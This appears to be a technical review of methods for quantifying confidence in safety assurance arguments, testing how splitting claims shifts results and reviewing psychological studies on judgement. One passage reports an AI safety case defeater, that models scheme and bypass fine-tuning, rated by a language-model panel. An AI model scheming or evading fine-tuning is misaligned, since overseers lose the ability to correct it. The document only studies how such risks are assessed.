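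Cutting the links more than halves the chance that faulty software passes. A wrong specification tends to produce both faulty software and a faulty oracle, so the oracle is most likely to fail when the software is faulty. A network copied from the argument would leave out this dependence, because the argument lists the specification and the oracle as separate subclaims. Cutting the links barely changes confidence after a pass, since confidence was already 98.5 per cent before the tests, but it lowers the remaining doubt from 0.21 to 0.09 per cent.

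Bloomfield and Rushby recommend ordinary propagation by default and a hand-built network for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. They suggest that simply drawing the network should reveal which steps those are.

### When the hazard list hardly matters

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues used a standard network pattern for each step of an argument. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell implausibly little, from 89.996 to 86.404 per cent.

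Confidence in safety is the confidence that the two hazards are gone, 90 per cent, times the probability that the premises are adequate. The result comes from a single table, which sets that probability to 0.8 if the hazard list is incomplete and the missing information is obtainable, and to 1 otherwise. Confidence in safety therefore can't fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, whatever an assessor believes about the hazard list. Zhao and colleagues themselves called the table's values "very arbitrary".

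Graydon and Holloway state an 85 per cent chance that the missing information is obtainable, but all the published results can be reproduced only with 20 per cent. With 85 per cent, the lower result would be 74.7 per cent, which is still hard to believe.

Bloomfield and Rushby would reject such an argument as unsound before doing any calculation. They also blame the use of one generic pattern for every argument. They get 0.009 per cent because they misquote Graydon and Holloway's lower input as 0.01 per cent. The correct input, 0.1 per cent, gives 0.09 per cent.

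Both methods implicitly assume a value for the probability that the system is safe if the list is incomplete. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mention a formula that uses a third value, setting confidence in a claim to one half whenever the justification for the step fails. They advise against using it because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports.

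| Method | Assumed confidence in safety if the list is incomplete | Result with 99.9% confidence in the list | Result with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' network | 86.4% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Hafver and colleagues' formula | 50% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Bloomfield and Rushby's product | 0% | 89.9% | 0.09% |

The three methods agree when the list of subclaims is almost certainly complete, but differ widely when it isn't. The assumed figure is the quantity *q* introduced at the start, and it should come from the assessor's knowledge of the system. A belief network can include *q* as a parameter, but a standard pattern sets its value in advance.

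In *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases*, Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina formally define what it means for a conclusion to be true and for context to limit its scope, then derive a general probability model from these definitions and represent it as a belief network. They report that the model gives the expected values in scenarios where earlier methods gave unrealistic ones. These results are a useful check on the definitions, but the assessor still has to supply the dependence between claims.

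### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, explain it with an indicator light. An observer might assign a belief mass of 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". The last 0.3 is uncommitted and represents ignorance. Belief that the light is on is 0.2, and its plausibility, one minus the belief that it is off, is 0.5.

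Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. Suppose one source assigns 0.6 to "H1 is true", 0.1 to "H1 is false" and 0.3 to "either", and another assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other. The products that favour "true" are

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63.

The products for "false" total 0.11, and the product for "either" is 0.09. The remaining 0.17 comes from pairs that contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.83, which gives 0.76 for "true", 0.13 for "false" and 0.11 for "either".

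Independence matters here as much as it does for the product of doubts. If the assessor combines the first source with a copy of itself, belief in H1 rises from 0.60 to 0.82 and the uncommitted mass, which represents ignorance, falls from 0.30 to 0.10, even though the copy adds no evidence.

The rule is also better suited to combining several sources of evidence about one claim than to combining several claims that must all be true. Graydon and Holloway tested a weighted version by Zeng, Lu and Zhong on an argument that engine software met four safety requirements. With strong evidence for all four, the belief mass on "very high" confidence in the top claim was 0.988. When they changed confidence in the fourth requirement from very high to very low, that mass fell only to 0.973. The calculation treated the four requirements as separate pieces of evidence for one claim, so strong support for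 three outweighed the low confidence in the fourth.

Subjective logic writes the three masses as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a base rate, the probability the assessor would use with no evidence. Herd and colleagues explain how to get these from counts. With *r* observations for a claim, *s* against it and a prior weight *W*, usually 2,

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

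Eighteen favourable observations give a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.10. If an author splits them into two sets of nine, each set gives a belief of 9/11, or 0.82. Subjective logic's rule for independent sources, cumulative fusion, amounts to adding the counts, so the two halves together give 18/20, or 0.90 again. Dempster's rule would give 0.97 for the same two halves. Cumulative fusion passes the invariance test for divided evidence because it includes the prior weight only once. But it treats copied observations as new ones, so two copies of all eighteen give 36/38, or 0.95.

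### Guiochet and colleagues' two kinds of argument

Guiochet and colleagues define confidence as a belief mass but set disbelief to zero, arguing that nobody would leave a false element in a safety case. This lets them use belief-network software for the calculations.

For alternative arguments, their example claims that a system is fit for use because tests were conclusive (B) and because engineers formally verified it (C). Confidence is 0.8 in B and 0.7 in C. Two further figures, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, give confidence in the claim if only B or only C has full support. (This *q* is unrelated to the earlier one.) The result is

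1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.857.

This is the product of the doubts, with each leg scaled down. If the author splits the formal verification into two reports and the assessor copies the figures for C to both, the result rises to 0.927.

For complementary arguments, which need all their parts, they designed their own formula after several simulations. Here *p* and *q* become weights for how much losing each part would lower confidence in the claim. With full confidence in every part, confidence in the claim equals the average weight, and each missing part multiplies this by one minus its weight. The same four figures give the results below for a complementary argument.

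| Change | Result with confidence 0.8 in B and 0.7 in C | Result if every part is certain |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Split B into two copies | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Split C into two copies | 0.39 | 0.77 |

The last column is more surprising, because splitting the heavier part raises the result and splitting the lighter part lowers it, even though no doubt remains about any part. Adding a third part that is certain but almost irrelevant, with a weight of 0.1, would lower the result from 0.80 to 0.57. Guiochet and colleagues mostly used this formula when they applied their method to a rehabilitation robot, since only two of the arguments in a confidence network of 65 nodes were alternatives.

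### Splitting a goal in the 2026 semantics

Herd and colleagues' semantics, published in May 2026, attaches an opinion (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) to each element of a GSN argument and an operator to each link. In their example, the top goal, G1, needs both G2 and G3. G4 and G5 support G2 by cumulative fusion, but G5 has no evidence yet and is completely uncertain. Either of two mitigation measures, G6 or G7, can satisfy G3. Every link passes on a belief of 0.95 if its premise is true.

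With their mixed evidence, the published opinion on G1 is 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Recalculating with standard operators and base rates of 0.5 gives almost the same figures, and makes it possible to change the argument:

| Change | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recalculated) | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Split G3 into two goals with the same opinion | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
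| Copy G4 into the empty G5 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Insert a goal that only groups G2 and G3 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fuse G6 and G7 instead of treating them as alternatives | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Conjunction counts a copied doubt twice, and cumulative fusion counts copied evidence twice. Subjective logic also has an averaging fusion operator for dependent evidence. It would leave the opinion unchanged when the author copies G4, but the author has to know that the evidence is dependent and choose this operator.

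The inserted goal lowers belief because the extra link brings another factor of 0.95. Under the product rule, regrouping did not change the result because intermediate claims added no factor of their own. An author can avoid the loss here by giving a purely definitional link full belief, but applying one default to every link will penalise a well-organised argument.

The choice of operator changes confidence the most, as it did when subclaims were relabelled in Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption behind conjunction and cumulative fusion often fails in real arguments, for example when several metrics rely on one dataset or AI model. As future work, they propose representing shared sources explicitly.

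### Certus and rules in words

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) presents a small programming language for expressing confidence in words instead of numbers. An assessor rates each leaf as "zero", "very low", "low", "medium", "high", "very high" or "certain". Each term stands for a fuzzy set, a range of confidence values that belong to it fully or partly. The case's author then writes a rule for each step of the argument.

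A built-in rule called FUSE scores confidence words from 0 to 6, averages them and rounds down. In Diemert and Weber's example, "medium" (3) and "very low" (1) average to 2, which is "low". If the author splits the medium claim into two medium ones, the average rises to 2.33 but still rounds down to "low". The answer stays "low" however many medium claims the author adds, because the average never reaches 3. If the author instead splits the very low claim into two very low ones, the average falls to 1.67 and rounds down to "very low", so a drop of 0.33 lowers the answer by a whole level.

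Authors can also give a parent claim the rating of its weakest support, which is the upper Fréchet bound applied to verbal ratings. Copying a subclaim then doesn't change the parent's rating, but a legitimate split can raise it, because each part is at least as probable as the whole. For example, a subclaim rated "medium" might divide into two parts that each deserve "high", and the lowest rating would then be "high".

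Hafver and colleagues' three-valued logic has a similar weakness. They call a claim true or false only when strong knowledge supports that verdict, and uncertain otherwise. Any uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain. Suppose strong knowledge requires 95 per cent confidence. A claim at 90 per cent is uncertain, but if it is split into two subclaims at 95 per cent each, both count as true and so does their parent.

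Custom rules in Certus at least force the author to reconsider after a split. One example concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The first claim covers the system's behaviour within its known scope, and the second covers unknown interactions with the rest of the vehicle. If confidence in the second claim is at least high, the parent takes the confidence of the first. Otherwise it takes the lower of the two confidences. Because the rule names both claims, an author who splits either one must write a new rule, which a reviewer can read.

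### Defaults in large arguments

Few people will write a custom rule for every step of a large argument. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort for an argument of about 350 elements, close to the average for six published cases. If assessors made every possible choice, a belief-network method by Hobbs and Lloyd would need 971 decisions, a Dempster–Shafer method 1,716 and Certus more than 10,000. If defaults covered four steps in five, the methods would take about 14, 26 and 13 hours respectively. These times assume five minutes for each decision about an item of evidence and half a minute for each decision about propagation. The Dempster–Shafer method needs two decisions per item of evidence.

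The result then depends mostly on the default weights. For the belief network, Diemert and Weber suggest that a tool could give each of *n* subclaims a weight of 1/*n*, where the weight is the drop in confidence if that subclaim alone is false. If a system has two hazards, one certainly controlled and one certainly not, and there is no other source of doubt, confidence in the parent claim is 0.5. Splitting the controlled hazard into nine lowers the weight of the uncontrolled one to 0.1 and raises confidence to 0.9. Hobbs and Lloyd's formula is meant for subclaims that are all needed, but with these weights it masks a failed subclaim much as an average does.

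### Compositional and invariant methods

Herd and colleagues call their semantics compositional, and Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence assessment to be compositional too. In a compositional method, the calculation runs from the leaves to the top claim, and each step uses only the results from the level below. This makes large arguments manageable and lets a reviewer trace a figure to its sources. However, a compositional method can still give different answers for two equivalent drawings of the same argument. An equal-weight average does this, so it fails the invariance test.

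Compositional methods have difficulty with shared evidence because the sources of doubt can't be recovered from a single figure. In the three-node example, the 0.932 passed up from H1 doesn't show how much of the doubt concerns the rig. Passing up belief, disbelief and uncertainty adds detail about the strength of the evidence, but still doesn't identify the rig as a source of doubt.

A step-by-step calculation can get the right answer if it keeps the cases where the shared assumption holds and fails separate until the subclaims are combined. H1 and H2 would each pass two figures up to the parent, 0.98 if the rig is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. Multiplying the figures within each case gives 0.9604 and 0.25. Averaging these products, weighted by the probability of each case, then gives 0.889.

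Herd and colleagues' treatment of assumptions already allows something close to this. A case author can leave a goal conditional on its assumption and pass the condition upwards, or "consume" the assumption at once to get an unconditional opinion. Their method marks a consumed assumption so that it isn't applied again higher up. The mark doesn't help if two branches each consume the same assumption before they meet, and doing so here would give 0.869. The case author has to keep the condition until the branches join.

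The amount of computation grows quickly, since ten shared assumptions that are each true or false produce 1,024 combinations. Belief-network software can often avoid working through them all when most claims depend on only a few others, but someone must first identify which assumptions the claims share.

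## How assessors' estimates change when a claim is split

When an author splits H1 into ten speed bands, no rule can return the original 0.95 unless the assessor's figures for the bands are consistent with it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to adjust their figures to make them consistent. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s by describing the same possibilities to people in different ways, and have mostly found that people adjust too little.

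The participants in these psychological experiments judged things like car trouble, causes of death and next week's weather, not assurance cases, and most were not experts. The results therefore suggest which errors to look for in a safety assessment, but not how large those errors would be.

### Why a car won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine faults, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

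College students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Failures from those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but this group put only 14.0 per cent there. A third group, whose tree left out the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7 per cent there instead of 61.1 per cent.

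Experienced mechanics did better than the students, but their estimate for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have.

Fischhoff and colleagues also split single branches in two. People gave the two new branches a larger combined share than they gave the original branch, so merging two branches would reduce their combined share. Adding detail to the tree without changing its branches made little difference.

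In the braking case, doubt about W, the claim that the hazard list is complete, corresponds to "all other problems". If a developer leaves a hazard off the list, the assessor should become more doubtful about W. The mechanics' results suggest that the assessor might add only half of the doubt that the hazard would have received if listed. The effect on the total could also be worse than in the experiment, where the shares had to add up to 100, so failures left out of one branch were counted in another. An assessor's doubts don't have a fixed total, so doubt about a missing hazard can drop out of the total.

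Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three possible explanations. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show, they may be unsure which causes count as "other", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The last would be a particular worry in a safety case, because the developer usually writes the list.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors when branches were missing, but still didn't fully adjust for the omission.

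### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their model, each description has a level of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

*s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A)).

Replacing a claim with a list of its parts, called unpacking, tends to increase the support people give it. In one experiment, people judged that 58 per cent of deaths have natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent.

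One possible explanation is that people take a question about cancer as a hint that cancer is common. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's phone number. The number was plainly arbitrary, but the average answers still added up to more than 100 per cent.

A split subclaim is a conjunction, so H1 is false if any of its parts is false. Doubt about H1 therefore has the same form as the deaths example: the design fails to control hydraulic faults *or* fails to control some other cause. Suppose the support for "H1 is false" is 1 and the support for "H1 is true" is 19, so doubt is 1/20, or 0.05. If naming the two kinds of failure raises the support for "H1 is false" to 1.4, doubt rises to 1.4/20.4, or 0.069, without any new evidence.

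Unpacking a claim into alternative legs, each a different way to establish it, might instead raise confidence in the claim. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found in 1995 that listing the different ways a patient could survive raised the judged chance of survival. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same happens with a safety argument.

Unpacking a category into examples does not always raise its judged probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unusual examples could lower it. An assessor might therefore judge loss of braking less likely when given a list of freak causes than when given only the phrase "loss of braking".

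In these experiments, the probabilities of the separate causes of death must add up to the total, because each person has only one underlying cause. In a safety case, however, several subclaims can be false together, as when one faulty hydraulic model undermines the subclaims for every speed band. An assessor whose doubts about the subclaims add up to more than their doubt about the original claim therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

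### Partition dependence

In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggested a different explanation. People start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance, which is called an ignorance prior, then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. Their final estimate therefore still depends on how somebody divided the possibilities. Fox and Clemen called this partition dependence, and argued that the earlier explanations of the fault-tree results couldn't fully account for it. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis also showed it.

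An assessor judging whether a claim is true or false considers two possibilities, so the ignorance prior is 0.5 however narrow the claim is. Suppose the right confidence in H1 is 0.95, the ten speed bands are independent, and each band deserves 0.995. If every estimate moves 2 per cent of the way towards 0.5, the assessor gives H1 0.941 and each band 0.985. Multiplying the ten band figures gives 0.861. This shift nearly triples the doubt about each band, from 0.005 to 0.015.

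Partition dependence could also distort the weights in a weighted average. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent, splitting the first into ten leaves the average at 72.5 per cent only if the ten parts together keep its weight of 0.5. An assessor who shifts the weights 30 per cent of the way towards equal weights for all eleven items would give the ten parts a combined weight of 0.62, which raises the average to 78 per cent.

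Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several experiments that Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003. They recruited 603 Americans online and varied only the wording of the questions. One version asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, and the median answer was about 24 per cent. The other asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven, and the median answer was about 15 per cent.

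The effect persisted when participants had some relevant information. In another scenario, they read part of a recommendation letter and judged how likely the candidate was to get a job offer. Ding and Feldman report a median estimate of 70 per cent when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50 per cent when it suggested ten.

The results were weaker on other questions. A question about share prices showed no clear difference, and wording did not affect whether people chose a risky option. In the replication, 21 per cent chose it under one wording and 24 per cent under the other, compared with 23 and 11 per cent in the original study. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

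### An experiment with 31 students

Experiments on assurance arguments themselves are rare. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques and listed an empirical assessment for only two. One is Cyra and Górski's method, which combines ratings of belief and uncertainty.

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on such arguments. Each student used a four-level decision scale, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and a six-level confidence scale, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure".

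The students worked in three groups, one for each rule. One rule applies to alternative legs, another to premises that each cover part of the claim, and the third to premises that are all needed. Each student rated the conclusions of five small arguments ten times each, with different ratings supplied for the premises or legs each time. They then repeated ten of these 50 assessments.

Cyra and Górski measured consistency by comparing each student's first and repeated answers, and accuracy by comparing the students' answers with the rule's results. The first two columns of figures below are their results, given in steps on the scale as root-mean-square differences, a kind of average that gives more weight to large gaps. The last column is an estimate of the gap that would remain even if the rule were perfect.

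| Rule and scale | First and repeated answers | Answers and rule | Answers and a perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative legs, confidence | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Alternative legs, decision | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Partial coverage, confidence | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Partial coverage, decision | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| All premises needed, confidence | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| All premises needed, decision | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

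Cyra and Górski concluded from the similarity of the first two columns that the rules were about as accurate as the data allowed, but this overstates the rules' accuracy. Two answers differ by the random error in both, while an answer differs from a perfect rule only by its own error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the second difference should be smaller by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Only the last row comes close to that ratio. In the other rows, the rules disagreed with the students, or the students disagreed with one another, by more than inconsistency alone would explain.

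"Accuracy" here also means agreement with the students' answers, not whether those answers were correct. Cyra and Górski fitted six constants for each rule to the same answers they used to score it. With 300 to 500 answers per rule, this probably improved the scores only a little, but the scores don't show how well the rules would work on other arguments. They also excluded seven of the 31 students, some for incomplete answers and some because their assessments seemed unreasonable. Excluding unreasonable answers makes it easier for a logical rule to fit the rest.

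The main limitation for the invariance test is that the researchers supplied the premise ratings, and nobody had to rate a claim and then rate its parts. Cyra and Górski knew that structure could be a problem, since they criticise an earlier version of the method for giving different assessments to different representations of the same argument. Their experiment didn't test whether the new version had solved this.

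When students saw the same argument again, they typically changed their answers by about one step on the confidence scale, which is a fifth of its length. A single assessor's estimates could therefore vary by more than the effect of a split.

Assurance practice provides little other evidence. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners and found that they most often gained confidence through peer review, searches for defeaters, and checklists. These methods rarely produce the numbers needed to compare confidence in a claim with confidence in its parts.

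### Language models as experts

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with a language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

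The procedure was validated on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All of them appeared after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. Its forecasts were also less extreme.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers were "yes", a forecaster who gave 40 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't show which questions were more likely to have that answer. Assessing a safety case also differs from forecasting public events, because the assessor has to judge claims about one design from technical evidence.

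Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the AI safety case discussed earlier. Over ten runs, the average probability that a defeater would hold was between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of them, and 19 per cent for the eighth, which was that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. The standard deviations between runs were 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues present as a sign of consistency.

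This shows that the procedure is fairly repeatable, but not that its answers are right. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. Giving more weight to the copies whose answers vary least doesn't help if those answers are wrong.

Barrett and colleagues did not ask the panel to judge the same claim both whole and in parts. Language models would suit that experiment well, because one copy could judge the whole claim and another its parts, with neither seeing the other's answers. The experiment would show how splitting a claim changes the model's estimates, but not how it changes those of human assessors.

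### Three studies that would settle more

Graydon and Holloway argued that the people who propose a technique have the burden of showing that it works, and that worked examples cannot do this. They called for three kinds of study.

The first would test repeatability, which is whether different analysts who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results. Cyra and Górski's repeated questions covered only part of this, because they tested whether each student answered consistently. Barrett and colleagues' ten runs tested the consistency of a single panel of models.

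The second is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people write different but acceptable arguments for one system. It is close to an experimental version of the invariance test. Researchers could also split some of one argument's claims without adding content, and randomly assign assessors to the original or the split version, to separate the effect of the rule from that of the estimates.

The third would test predictive power by comparing calculated confidence with how systems later performed, which would be slow and expensive. If a technique gave a confidence of 0.95 to many systems when the correct figure was 0.90, researchers would need about 150 systems to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. They would also need to know whether each top claim was true, which for a claim about a pfd could take thousands of failure-free demands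 per system.

No published study appears to have carried out the second or third proposal. Like the older methods, newer ones have mostly been presented with derivations and worked examples. In their scalability analysis, Diemert and Weber estimated how long several methods would take to apply but did not assess whether the results were right.

### Comparing a claim with its parts

Until such studies exist, a project can test whether splitting a claim changes its own assessors' estimates. One group estimates confidence in the whole claim, and another group, with the same evidence, estimates confidence in each part. Neither group should see the other's answers, because the second group may otherwise just divide the first group's doubt among the parts.

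If the parts together say exactly what the whole claim says, the Fréchet bounds limit how the two sets of figures can differ. Suppose the first group's confidence in H1 is 0.95, and the author has split it into hydraulic faults and every other cause:

| Confidence in the two parts | Doubt about H1 that the parts allow | Consistent with 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.07 | Yes |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.03 | No, the parts are too confident or the whole is too doubtful |
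| 0.98 and 0.93 | 0.07 to 0.09 | No, one part is less probable than the whole |

When a claim is split into many parts, such as the ten speed bands, the allowed range becomes too wide to rule out many estimates. A stricter check is to list the separate sources of doubt and ask assessors about each one. In the earlier example, a 4 per cent doubt about the hydraulic model and a separate 1 per cent doubt about each band give 0.87 for H1, which doesn't match the 0.95 for the whole claim.

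The gap doesn't show which figure is wrong. Splitting the claim may have reminded an assessor of a real problem, such as a vibration that affects the brakes only at high speed. In that case, 0.95 was too high. But if nobody can give a reason for the 1 per cent in each band, it may just be the smallest doubt the assessors felt comfortable writing down, and the figures for the bands need to change. Automatically rescaling the parts to match the whole would hide any real problem that the split had revealed.

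Some precautions make the comparison more reliable. Cyra and Górski's results suggest using several assessors, because one person's answers vary so much, and assigning them to the two groups at random. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking produced a smaller excess when people judged frequencies, so assessors could estimate how many of 1,000 designs with similar evidence would have each problem. To check W, the project could give two groups hazard lists of different lengths. The group with the shorter list should doubt its completeness more, and the extra doubt should cover the hazards that only the other group saw.
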